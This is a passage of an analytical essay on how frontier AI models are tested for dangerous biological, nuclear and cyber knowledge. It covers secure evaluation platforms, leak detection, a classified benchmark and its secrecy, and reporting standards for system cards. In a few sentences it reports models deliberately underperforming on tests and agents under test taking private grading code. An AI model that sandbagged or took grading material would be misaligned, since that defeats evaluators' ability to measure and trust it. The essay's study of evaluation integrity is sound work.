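Bucknall and colleagues also suggest using a trusted intermediary, who would see the whole test and tell each side only what it needs to know. NIST's new platform, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), works in roughly this way. NIST (2026) published the plan for it on 24 July. An organization submits an unpublished dataset and a task, and developers submit models. NIST runs the models on the data and publishes their scores, with measures of uncertainty, on a leaderboard. Only NIST and the organization that supplied the data hold it.

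With this arrangement, a developer and a data owner who distrust each other need only trust NIST. The arrangement avoids the complications of enclaves, but a breach at NIST could expose both sides' secrets. In its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs*, NIST promises to protect submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, the US label for government information that is sensitive but not secret.

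The platform does not yet test for dangerous knowledge. Its first three tasks concern quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), genomics data and events in videos, and it launched with results from one model. NIST plans to add tasks in four phases, eventually reaching hundreds. It warns that scores on so few tasks may not generalize to others. NIST has separately announced that it is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers' and data owners' assets.

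### The rules SecureBio works by

Most evaluators still depend on the developer's cooperation, so the terms of access matter as much as the technology. The main published standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce describes as a network of independent evaluation organizations working in the public interest (*AI Evaluator Forum*). One condition is "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, object that AEF-1 does not specify which kind of access each case requires.

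SecureBio, which helped write the AEF-1 standard, has published how it applies the standard to its own biology tests. It asks for two versions of the model. One is a snapshot as close as possible to what the public will get, with the same tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. This guards against a developer submitting one model for testing and releasing another. Bucknall and colleagues compare the danger to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected an official emissions test and ran more cleanly during it. An AI developer would not need a way to detect the test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls which version the evaluator reaches. The tested and released models can also differ without any intent to deceive, since developers often keep changing a model until its release. An evaluator who starts early gets more time but may test a model that differs from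 the final one.

SecureBio also asks for a version of the model without safeguards, so that it does not mistake a refusal for a lack of knowledge. Comparing the two versions indicates how much knowledge the safeguards suppress.

Beyond AEF-1, SecureBio has its own rules to keep its tests from leaking:

- **Summary scores only.** Developers receive overall results and, for private tests, no solutions. A company that knew which questions its model had failed could train on those particular topics and raise the score without improving the model more generally. The disadvantage is that the developer cannot point out a question whose official answer is wrong.
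- **No training on the test.** This guards against a leaked test giving a falsely high or falsely low score. SecureBio cannot watch a company's training runs, so it needs other ways to detect a breach.
- **Held-out sets.** SecureBio shares some tasks with no outside organization and regularly compares models' scores on these and on the other tasks. This can reveal a leak that nobody has reported.
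- **Canary strings.** A canary string is a distinctive piece of text placed in a test file. If it turns up on a public website, the file has probably leaked. Developers can also use it to find and remove the file from their training data. It gives no warning if someone copies or rewords a question and leaves the string out.

Two of AEF-1's other conditions concern independence. SecureBio sometimes charges companies for the cost of testing, but it discloses this and never accepts payment that depends on the results. It also controls the analysis in its public reports, although developers may ask it to redact confidential business information.

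SecureBio says its procedures would prevent harmful misuse even if a company broke its contract. This claim is more plausible for the answers than for the questions, because SecureBio withholds the answers, but a developer could record the questions during a test, including the held-out ones.

### Signs that a test has gone wrong

A higher score on shared questions than on equally hard held-out ones suggests a leak, but small question sets make the gap hard to interpret. If a test has 322 shared questions and 100 held-out ones, and a model gets about half of each set right, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 11 percentage points. A leak that raised the shared score by 5 points would therefore probably go unnoticed.

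If the held-out questions are harder, every model will show a gap. Evaluators can allow for this by comparing the gap across models. If a developer's earlier models scored 3 points higher on the shared questions than on the held-out ones, and its new model scores 18 points higher, the extra 15 points need explaining. A higher score on the held-out questions is also a warning, because the developer may have suppressed only the answers to the shared questions. If both sets have leaked, comparing them may reveal nothing.

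If a model's score keeps rising as the evaluator improves the prompts, allows more attempts or adds tools, the evaluator has probably done too little to draw out its knowledge, and the latest score is only a lower limit on what the model can do. A careful evaluator continues until further effort brings little improvement, and reports the intermediate results.

Testing takes time, which evaluators often don't get. The European Union's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. A low score from a one-week test is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, even if the questions were good.

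The kind of access matters too. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels:

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send questions and read the answers, in some cases from a version without safeguards | A basic measure of what the model can do |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal data, such as the probability of each possible next word, and train the model further on chosen examples | More precise scores, and a better estimate of the model's upper limit |
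| White-box | Also examine and alter the model's internal workings | A chance of finding abilities that questions alone miss |

An evaluator with access to a model's output probabilities can see how likely the model is to choose the right answer without asking the same question many times. Further training can bring out knowledge that the model does not show in its ordinary answers. Allowing either carries risks for the developer. For example, outsiders can use the probabilities to work out parts of the model's design.

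For now, an evaluator may have to choose between keeping the questions strictly secret and getting the deeper access needed to investigate the model thoroughly. In the enclave pilots, both sides had to approve the code before it ran. That suits a fixed list of questions, but an evaluator trying to draw out hidden knowledge usually needs to change the approach after seeing the first results, and each change could require another round of approval.

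When an evaluator's access is limited, the developer can at least share information about its own tests. OpenAI, for example, confirmed to METR that METR's findings on one model did not contradict the company's internal results. Sharing this information requires little from the developer and could reveal that an outside test missed something, although the evaluator has to trust the company's account.

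Evaluators may also need to see the model's written reasoning, which can help them tell whether the model can't do a task, refuses to do it, or isn't trying. Some models have deliberately underperformed on tasks they could do, and more attempts or better prompts may not reveal this. According to OpenAI, AI agents under test in July 2026 obtained private grading code from the company's research computers. Evaluators who test agents therefore have to keep grading material from both the model and the developer.

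## Government tests that use classified material

Private evaluators such as SecureBio and Scale can write hard questions about biology and chemistry, but none can test a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons in much depth, because US law keeps much of that knowledge secret. Only people with a security clearance may write questions that draw on the secret material or judge the answers, and most employees of AI companies don't have one. The government therefore has to have its own specialists test the model, and then decide how much to tell the company and the public.

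### Testing Claude for nuclear knowledge

In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Claude models, which means trying to make them give harmful answers. Claude ran in a Top Secret cloud, so NNSA staff could use classified knowledge without sharing it with Anthropic. Anthropic says nuclear information is so sensitive that a private company would struggle to assess the risk alone.

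The public has learned very little from that year of testing. In its announcement, Anthropic did not give a score or the number of questions, or say whether any of Claude's answers would have helped someone build a weapon.

The Biden administration wanted the government to do more of this work. In October 2024, President Biden sent the heads of the main security, intelligence and science agencies a memorandum calling for tests of AI models' nuclear risks that could use classified data. The work with Anthropic, which had begun six months earlier, shows how such a test can produce something that people without clearances can use.

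### A classifier built from an unclassified list

Anthropic did publish figures for a classifier, a program that sorts content into categories as a spam filter sorts email. This one picks out conversations that may concern the development of nuclear weapons, and is supposed to leave alone those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The two organizations built it in five steps:

1. NNSA used what it had learned from red teaming to write a list of risk indicators. The list is controlled but not classified, so Anthropic's staff could see it.
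2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA and generated hundreds of synthetic ones, some concerning and some harmless.
4. The classifier labelled these prompts, and NNSA checked its labels against the expected ones.
5. Anthropic adjusted the classifier in response, and the two sides repeated the cycle.

Anthropic and NNSA used synthetic prompts because neither could share its real data. Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, and NNSA had to keep some of its information classified. Synthetic prompts are much simpler than a secure enclave, and the two sides could start as soon as they had agreed on the list. However, the test covers only the kinds of conversation they thought of.

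The exercise's published figures measure whether a classifier recognises dangerous questions, not whether Claude could answer them, so they cannot replace the missing red-teaming results on Claude's knowledge.

### What 96% accuracy shows

In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

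These three figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were dangerous. The classifier raised no false alarms, so every error was a dangerous prompt that it missed. Those errors were 3.8% of all the prompts and 5.2% of the dangerous ones, and 3.8 / 5.2 is about 73%. A classifier that flagged everything would therefore have had an accuracy of about 73%.

Anthropic gives the number of prompts only as "hundreds". If there were 300, the 95% margin of error on the overall accuracy would be

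1.96 × √(0.962 × 0.038 / 300) ≈ 0.022

or about two percentage points either way. The detection rate rests on the 219 or so dangerous prompts alone, which widens its margin to about three points.

The absence of false alarms is the least certain result, because only about 81 of the 300 prompts would have been harmless. When a test of *n* cases produces no errors, a common rule of thumb puts the highest plausible error rate at 3/*n*. Here that is 3/81, or 3.7%. The classifier might therefore wrongly flag as many as one in 27 harmless conversations about nuclear topics and still produce no false alarms in this test.

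All these margins assume that the prompts were independent of one another and similar to real conversations. Prompts generated from a shared stock of examples tend to resemble each other, so 300 of them carry less information than 300 unrelated conversations. If the final figures come from prompts that Anthropic had already used in its repeated adjustments to the classifier, they also overstate how well it would do on new ones. A fresh set of prompts, written by people who had not worked on the classifier, would avoid this.

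The share of flagged conversations that are dangerous depends partly on how common dangerous conversations are, so it can't be calculated from the classifier's detection and false-alarm rates alone, even if those are measured perfectly. In real use, dangerous conversations surely make up far less than 73% of the total. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 conversations touch on nuclear topics and one in 1,000 is dangerous. The classifier would catch about 95 of the 100 dangerous ones. The table shows how the share of flagged conversations that are dangerous changes with the false-alarm rate.

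| Assumed false-alarm rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Dangerous conversations flagged | Share of flags that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 95 | 49% |
| 1% | 999 | 95 | 9% |
| 3.7% | 3,696 | 95 | 2.5% |

A reviewer would find a real problem in about half of the flagged conversations in the first case and in one out of forty in the last. A test with 81 harmless prompts can barely distinguish these cases. A test set split evenly between dangerous and harmless prompts would have the same weakness unless it was very large.

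By the same rule of thumb, Anthropic would need about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms to show that the rate was below 0.1%. Anthropic could easily collect these prompts without NNSA's help, since questions about reactor coursework or arms control treaties involve no secrets.

### What real use added

Anthropic then ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's real traffic, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic then used hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together, and the extra context showed that these were harmless.

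A second check like this raises the share of alarms that are genuine, but it cannot catch a dangerous conversation that the classifier missed.

The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own red teamers, who were deliberately sending concerning prompts and did not know it was running. This is better evidence than the synthetic test in one respect, because the red teamers wrote their prompts without the classifier in mind. But Anthropic does not report how many of these prompts they sent or how many the classifier missed, and someone planning real harm might be less obvious than a tester.

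Anthropic concludes that the classifier "still performed well" on real traffic, but gives no rates. The rate of missed conversations would be especially hard to measure, because someone would have to read a random sample of the conversations that the classifier passed as harmless. On the illustrative figures above, only five of the roughly 100,000 conversations would be dangerous and unflagged, so a reader could go through thousands without finding one.

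### Does Claude know any nuclear secrets?

Heidy Khlaaf, a nuclear safety specialist and chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, doubts that the classifier protects anything. In the institute's summary of her argument, she calls Anthropic's promise "both a magic trick and security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

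Anthropic notes that the same physics underlies reactors and weapons, and says it wants to monitor whether increasingly capable models can give users dangerous technical knowledge. It also describes the classifier as a way to identify misuse. A developer might want to know that a user is trying to build a nuclear weapon even if the model has no secrets to reveal.

The disagreement is about what a model can work out from unclassified text. Khlaaf is probably right that developers don't train their public models on classified documents. A strong model might still combine open physics and engineering in ways that would help a weapons programme, and only people who know the classified answers can judge how close it comes. NNSA's specialists were able to make that judgement for a year. They then wrote risk indicators, which suggests they thought the danger worth monitoring, but an agency responsible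 for nuclear weapons might write them as a precaution even if its specialists had learned nothing new from Claude. Outsiders cannot settle the question without NNSA's findings.

### The classified cyber benchmark

In 2026 the US government made a classified test the basis of its policy on AI models that can hack. President Trump rejected a draft executive order in May, hours before he was due to sign it, and signed the final version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The draft would have given the government 90 days with new models, while the final order allows 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser who reportedly led the opposition to the draft, said the shorter period would let AI companies comply without delaying their releases.

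The text of the order, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up two things. One was a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities", with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models cross it, after consulting CISA and White House officials. The other was a voluntary framework with three parts:

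- A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered.
- It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
- It can work with the government to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to the other trusted partners, which may be some time before the public gets it. News reports often describe the period as a review before public release. Thirty calendar days are about 21 working days, close to the 20 in the European Union's code of practice, but 30 days is the maximum and a developer could offer less.

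The order covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that knew a great deal about making biological viruses would not qualify if it was poor at hacking.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a neutral briefing for legislators, identifies further gaps in the order, which does not define a covered frontier model and provides no new money. Dangerous models could go undetected if major developers declined to take part, if the agencies drew the criteria too narrowly, or if the review was too short. The briefing also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about many models would be a new target for attackers.

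### How voluntary the arrangement is

A developer can refuse to hand over its model, but the NSA can still classify the model as covered. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, made this point in a post that Breaking Defense quoted. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might not learn why its model crossed the threshold. It also has no way to contest the benchmark, which it cannot see.

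The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, but the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". The government's other powers are the strongest support for this view. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The administration has since lifted the restrictions, but other developers have reason to wonder what would happen if they refused a request for access.

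The NSA hopes for broad participation. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Kosiba did not name the companies involved or say whether any had provided an unreleased model.

The White House told developers in August that the programme would not include open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release. The administration was promoting such models at the time. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, wanted American ones to become a leading choice around the world.

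### The halt to CAISI's public reports

When Trump signed the order, the government already had a civilian testing centre, CAISSI, then still called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the centre had expanded its testing agreements with developers in May. The centre also published some of its findings, for example in evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

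A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Cairncross had directed CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the details, which came from unnamed sources. Officials were increasingly worried that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They expected CAISI to keep testing models and sharing the results within the government. Some in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

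Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a 26 June letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser. Budd (2026) supported a role for the NSA but asked that CAISI be allowed to publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and pointed out that CAISI had used its reports on DeepSeek to warn American businesses about security flaws in the company's models.

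The reported pause was broader than the order required. The order makes the cyber benchmark classified but does not mention CAISI's reports, which also covered models that anyone could download and test. Later that year, in October, Scale published DualChem, which included some results from work with the centre. But a report from Scale does not replace a government body's own account of its findings.

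### A framework that only participants can read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their 1 August deadline. Three days later, people familiar with the discussions said only participating companies would see it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Companies not invited to the briefings knew nothing of its contents. It was also unclear whether any allied government could be a trusted partner.

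The Protect Democracy Project's lawsuit, filed on 1 September, sought the framework's text, its legal authority and the names of the participating companies. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the group's complaint that the executive branch is choosing which products companies may release, and to which customers, without oversight from Congress or outside experts. The government handed over 132 pages by mid-September, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The text was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments.

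On 30 October Cairncross's office refused to release any of the remaining 30 records it had found, 60 pages in all, but had to provide an index of them, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July, which the office withheld partly on national security grounds and partly to protect internal deliberations. As of 6 November the framework remained secret, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the refusal was lawful.

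Despite the refusal, the index shows that most of the records are messages to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. Officials had therefore begun to clear partners about five weeks before the date on the framework, and at least one model had apparently received the "covered" label. The government withheld the partners' names because it had derived them from the companies' confidential customer lists. The index does not show how the NSA tests a model or where the threshold lies.

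### How much needs to be secret

There are strong reasons to classify the contents of a benchmark. Hickok (2026) criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* but accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. Developers who could see the test would also have a reason to train a model to score just below the threshold, since crossing it brings a request for government access. Companies are also more likely to share an unreleased model if they trust the government to keep the model's details confidential.

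Hickok objects mostly to the secrecy and limited oversight surrounding the test. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. Researchers and smaller companies cannot find out how the agencies set the threshold or whether they apply it consistently. Even the engineers who built a model may not learn how it performed unless they have clearances. By contrast, when the government judges the safety of drugs or cars, it publishes criteria and keeps records that courts and independent experts can eventually examine. Hickok also expects few foreign governments to trust the NSA's verdict on an American model.

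Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes that the government could keep some technical detail classified but publish the kinds of capability that make a model covered, the standard of evidence, and how the NSA's director reaches a decision. This seems right, because developers could then plan for a review, and an attacker would gain almost nothing from reading, for example, that a model is covered if it can find unknown flaws in widely used software without human help. NNSA has already turned classified expertise into a document that people without clearances can use, and the NSA could write a similar description of the hacking skills it looks for.

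Even with published criteria, someone outside the NSA would have to see the test to check whether the agency applied them correctly. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department choose federally funded research centres to do this, and names candidates such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and parts of MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation acknowledges that the extra step would take time and resources, but considers this manageable. It also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

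An outside check matters more here because the NSA has a stake in the outcome. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reports that the agency already uses a version of Anthropic's Mythos model experimentally, both to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well it finds weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. That experience makes the NSA a knowledgeable judge of hacking ability, but the agency also wants access to every advanced model, and it requests early access by calling a model "covered". CISA, one of the few other bodies with a say, is badly weakened. According to the Brennan Center, it has lost a third of its workforce and almost every senior career official under the Trump administration.

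The proposed assessors would be more independent of the AI companies than of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, already pays them under contract and would also choose them under this proposal. They could catch a badly marked question or a threshold that gave inconsistent results for two similar models, but they might hesitate to tell an important client that its whole approach was wrong. Congress could reduce that problem by having the assessors report to the Government Accountability Office as well as to the agencies.

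## Reporting results when the questions cannot be published

A developer can describe a test in detail while keeping every question secret. The Virology Capabilities Test reports the number of questions, the experience of the virologists who wrote them and the average score of experts (22.1%). These facts would not help an attacker, and without them a reader could not tell whether a model's score of 50% was high or low.

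AI companies usually publish their results in a model report, also called a system card, that accompanies a new model. Readers need to know what each test measures, why that ability matters, how many questions the test has and of what type, who wrote them, and how well people do on it. The report should also name the version of the model that evaluators tested, describe how hard they tried to draw out its knowledge, give the uncertainty of each score, and say what result would have changed the company's decision. The number of questions matters because it affects the margin of error, which is about 5 percentage points for the virology test's 322 questions but would be about 17 for a test with 33.

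### The STREAM standard

STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025 after consulting 23 outside experts, turns these needs into 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum requirement, or a whole point for meeting the fuller one. Some criteria are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

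The first three criteria connect the test to a threat. The report must say which ability the test measures and describe the kind of attacker, the route to harm and the help from AI that would cause concern. It must explain which scores would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability, and whether the evaluators chose those scores before running the test. It must also give one example question with an answer, and say whether it is typical.

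Nine criteria cover how evaluators built and marked the test. Three apply to every test: the number of questions, the answer format and scoring method, and who wrote the answer key and how they checked it. Only these three apply to multiple-choice tests. If people marked written answers, the report must also say who they were, how they worked (for instance, whether they knew which answers came from a model) and how often they agreed. If an AI model marked them, the report must name the model, describe its instructions and say whether anyone compared its marks with those of human experts.

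The report must identify the version of the model tested, list the safeguards that were active and any efforts to bypass them, and describe the prompts, tools, number of attempts and amount of computing power allowed. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing versions both with and without safeguards. In one OpenAI report, the version with safeguards scored higher on two chemical and biological tests than the version without them, which suggests that removing safeguards can damage a model's performance.

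STREAM calls for suitable summary scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and any results under different conditions. The average score shows how the model usually performs, but the highest score also matters because a single dangerous answer could be enough to cause harm.

Five criteria concern the comparison needed to interpret a score. If people took the test, the report must state who they were, how the evaluators recruited them, what they scored, how their test differed from the model's, and how much time, help and incentive they had. If nobody took it, the report must explain why and offer another comparison. Many companies compare a new model only with earlier ones. McCaslin and colleagues warn that this can hide a worrying level of ability, because each model looks only slightly better than the last.

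The last five criteria cover the company's judgement:

- what it concluded about the risk, and which evidence led it there
- what evidence would have changed that conclusion, and whether it recorded this in advance
- how much the model's performance might improve over the next three to six months, or 12 to 24 months for an open-weight model
- how long its staff had to consider the results before release
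- any notable uncertainties or disagreements among the people who interpreted the results

A company does not lose points for leaving a hazardous detail out of its report if the report states that the company gave that specific detail to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and the body provides a statement about it. For an example question, the company can simply black out the dangerous parts, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is.

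STREAM measures only how well a company reports its tests, so a company can get full marks for a badly designed test if it describes the test honestly. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* proposes separate reporting rules for safeguards.

### How three reports from 2025 compared

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, three of STREAM's authors, used the standard to assess company reports published before it existed. They chose OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed available. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the report separately, and all three then settled any differences. Only one researcher made the first assessment of Google's report. The companies'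 safety teams could object to the scores before they became final.

None of the reports came close to meeting the whole standard. Google's report fully or partly met at most 5 of the 19 applicable criteria for any one test, and Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23. OpenAI's met 11 of 20 for a test of laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk.

The companies could have done considerably better by copying each other. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion in full or in part, and for eight, at least one met it in full. Google gave confidence intervals for its virology results but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals.

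No report met the other seven criteria. The most notable gaps were example questions, full details of how evaluators drew out the model's knowledge, and the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. Secrecy might explain the first two, because an example can reveal a hazard and a successful method can help attackers. It is a weaker excuse for the third, because a company can state, without revealing anything about the questions, that it would have raised its risk rating if the model had beaten experts on two tests.

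Reports can mislead readers by omitting the limits of a test format. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, which suggested no progress. It had used an easier format with one correct option per question. When SecureBio tested both models in the harder format it recommends, where a model must find every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. SecureBio had not published its recommendation when OpenAI wrote the report, but OpenAI could still have warned readers that the test might no longer distinguish between strong models in the easier format.

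Google compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and might have matched them on the others. Their comparison is also flawed, because the experts took a harder format of the virology test than Gemini did, which makes the model look better. They would not have needed to make this comparison if Google had published a human score in the same format.

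Anthropic described a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons but showed none of them, so readers could not tell whether the questions called for isolated facts or for planning. A redacted example would have helped, with little risk of leaking the test.

### Sorting details by audience

STREAM defines what the public needs to know, while the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on reporting biology tests sorts information into three tiers according to who can safely see it.

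| Tier | Audience | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The research question, general method, participants' expertise, models tested, example tasks, method of analysis, main findings and limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, known researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and interpretation, and techniques used to improve the model's performance |
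| 3 | Those responsible for managing the risk, such as the developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private test questions |

Information can move between tiers. Details of a weakness might go to more people once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. If a test shows that a model has crossed a danger threshold, information can also move to a more restricted tier, and the evaluators may publish little more than the overall level of risk.

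STREAM and the Forum disagree mainly about whether to publish details of the effort to draw out a model's knowledge. STREAM asks companies to publish as much as they safely can, while the Forum puts these details in the second tier. The Forum acknowledges that many experts wanted them public but says they did not reach a consensus. It suggests publishing less revealing facts, such as the number of hours that evaluators spent. That would help, though an evaluator can spend many hours on a poor method. The Forum's public tier also does not include the result that would have changed the decision.

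Some of the experts the Forum consulted argue that a company should publish more when it claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. If the claim is true, the details are less hazardous, and outsiders need them to check whether the evaluators tried hard enough. This rule is sensible, but if companies publish details only when the results are reassuring, readers will take a short report as a warning, and a company with worrying results will have a reason to give some other explanation for withholding details.

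### Who decides what to redact

The Forum's tiers do not specify who decides whether a detail is too hazardous to publish. Developers have the most to gain from hiding bad results, so SecureBio lets them request redactions to protect business secrets, but not to conceal a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. SecureBio also withholds hazardous material, which it identifies from an existing list of biological topics that models should refuse to discuss, from the advice of academics, civil society and governments, or from both. Whenever it redacts something, it says whether the missing material affects its conclusions.

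That last rule is especially useful because readers otherwise cannot tell whether a redacted paragraph contains a minor technical detail or the main reason for doubt. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers a different kind of risk, misaligned AI agents at four companies, similarly states that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions.

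California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. In the published version, they must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and they must keep the full text for five years. The Act does not require developers to say whether a redaction affects their conclusions, as SecureBio does.

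The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, relies more on confidential reporting to a regulator. A company that signs it gives an unredacted report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models, by the time it puts the model on the market. The company publishes a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can remove material from the summary to protect its safeguards and commercial secrets. Signing is voluntary, but the code is meant to help companies meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act.

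Both regimes affect current reports. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) lists both among the regimes that apply to its models.

### Reading one system card

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use, and vetted users can get Mythos, which is less restricted in fields such as biology. The card's chemical and biological section addresses two thresholds. A model crosses the first if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make a known weapon. It crosses the second if it could replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new one. Anthropic treats the model as having crossed the first but judges that it has not crossed the second.

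The table marks how much the section tells readers about the main points in STREAM.

| Point | Status | What the section gives |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | Stated | Both thresholds, with the kind of user each concerns |
| Example question | Not given | No sample from the virology tests, though the experts' rating scales appear in full |
| Number of questions | Partly stated | Given for several tests, but not for the Virology Capabilities Test |
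| Authors of the tests | Summarised | Names of the organizations, with earlier cards cited for detailed descriptions |
| Model version | Summarised | "Several" scores come from an earlier version without safeguards, but not which ones |
| Effort to draw out knowledge | Partly stated | Time, computing and attempts for the new-weapon tests, but much less for the known-weapon tests |
| Scores | Stated | Results for each automated test, many with the spread between runs |
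| Comparison | Stated | Expert scores or standard software for most of the tests |
| Result that would have changed the decision | Summarised | A list of disqualifying weaknesses, but no set of results that would have crossed the second threshold |
| Time to consider the results | Not given | No dates or number of days |

The table uses "not given" rather than "withheld" because the section does not explain these gaps. Readers cannot tell whether an example question is missing because it was hazardous, because Anthropic had already described the test, or because nobody thought to include one. A short list of deliberate omissions would fix this.

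Anthropic changed its software for running the Virology Capabilities Test and gives scores from both versions for two older models. Claude Opus 5 scored 59% and Claude Mythos 5 scored 56% on the old version, but on the new one their order reversed, with Opus 5 at 55% and Mythos 5 at 59%. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the new version, and its small differences from the other two mean very little given that reversal. All three models scored far above the expert average of 22.1%, which Anthropic still uses as its threshold for notable ability, so the threshold no longer distinguishes between new models.

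The card also contradicts itself about which model Anthropic tested. It first says that all the risk evaluations used the final version of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, it says that several scores came from an earlier version without safeguards, which refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks. Anthropic believes this makes no significant difference to its conclusions, but does not say how many tasks were affected.

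Anthropic's judgement on new weapons depends mainly on experts who worked with Mythos 5.1. The model beat at least the lower of Anthropic's marks on both automated tests relevant to this threshold, which Anthropic considers necessary but not sufficient. The experts rated the model's help from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for the rare insight of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median was 2, and none of the experts gave it 4. Two of the three chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable expert, but the third gave it 0.

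Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the chemists' disagreement and reporting a result that partly counts against its conclusion. In an exercise on protecting crops from an engineered disease, the graders could not reliably tell whether work came from teams with specialists or teams with general microbiologists. Anthropic agrees with the organizers that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. But it does not give the five teams' scores, so readers cannot judge how close their results were.

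Anthropic bases its decision on weaknesses such as a lack of original ideas and poor strategic judgement. It suspects these weaknesses were somewhat worse in the version without safeguards, which the experts generally used. If so, the tests may have understated how capable the final model is. Anthropic says it saw similar weaknesses in the final version, and that the problem modestly lowers its confidence.

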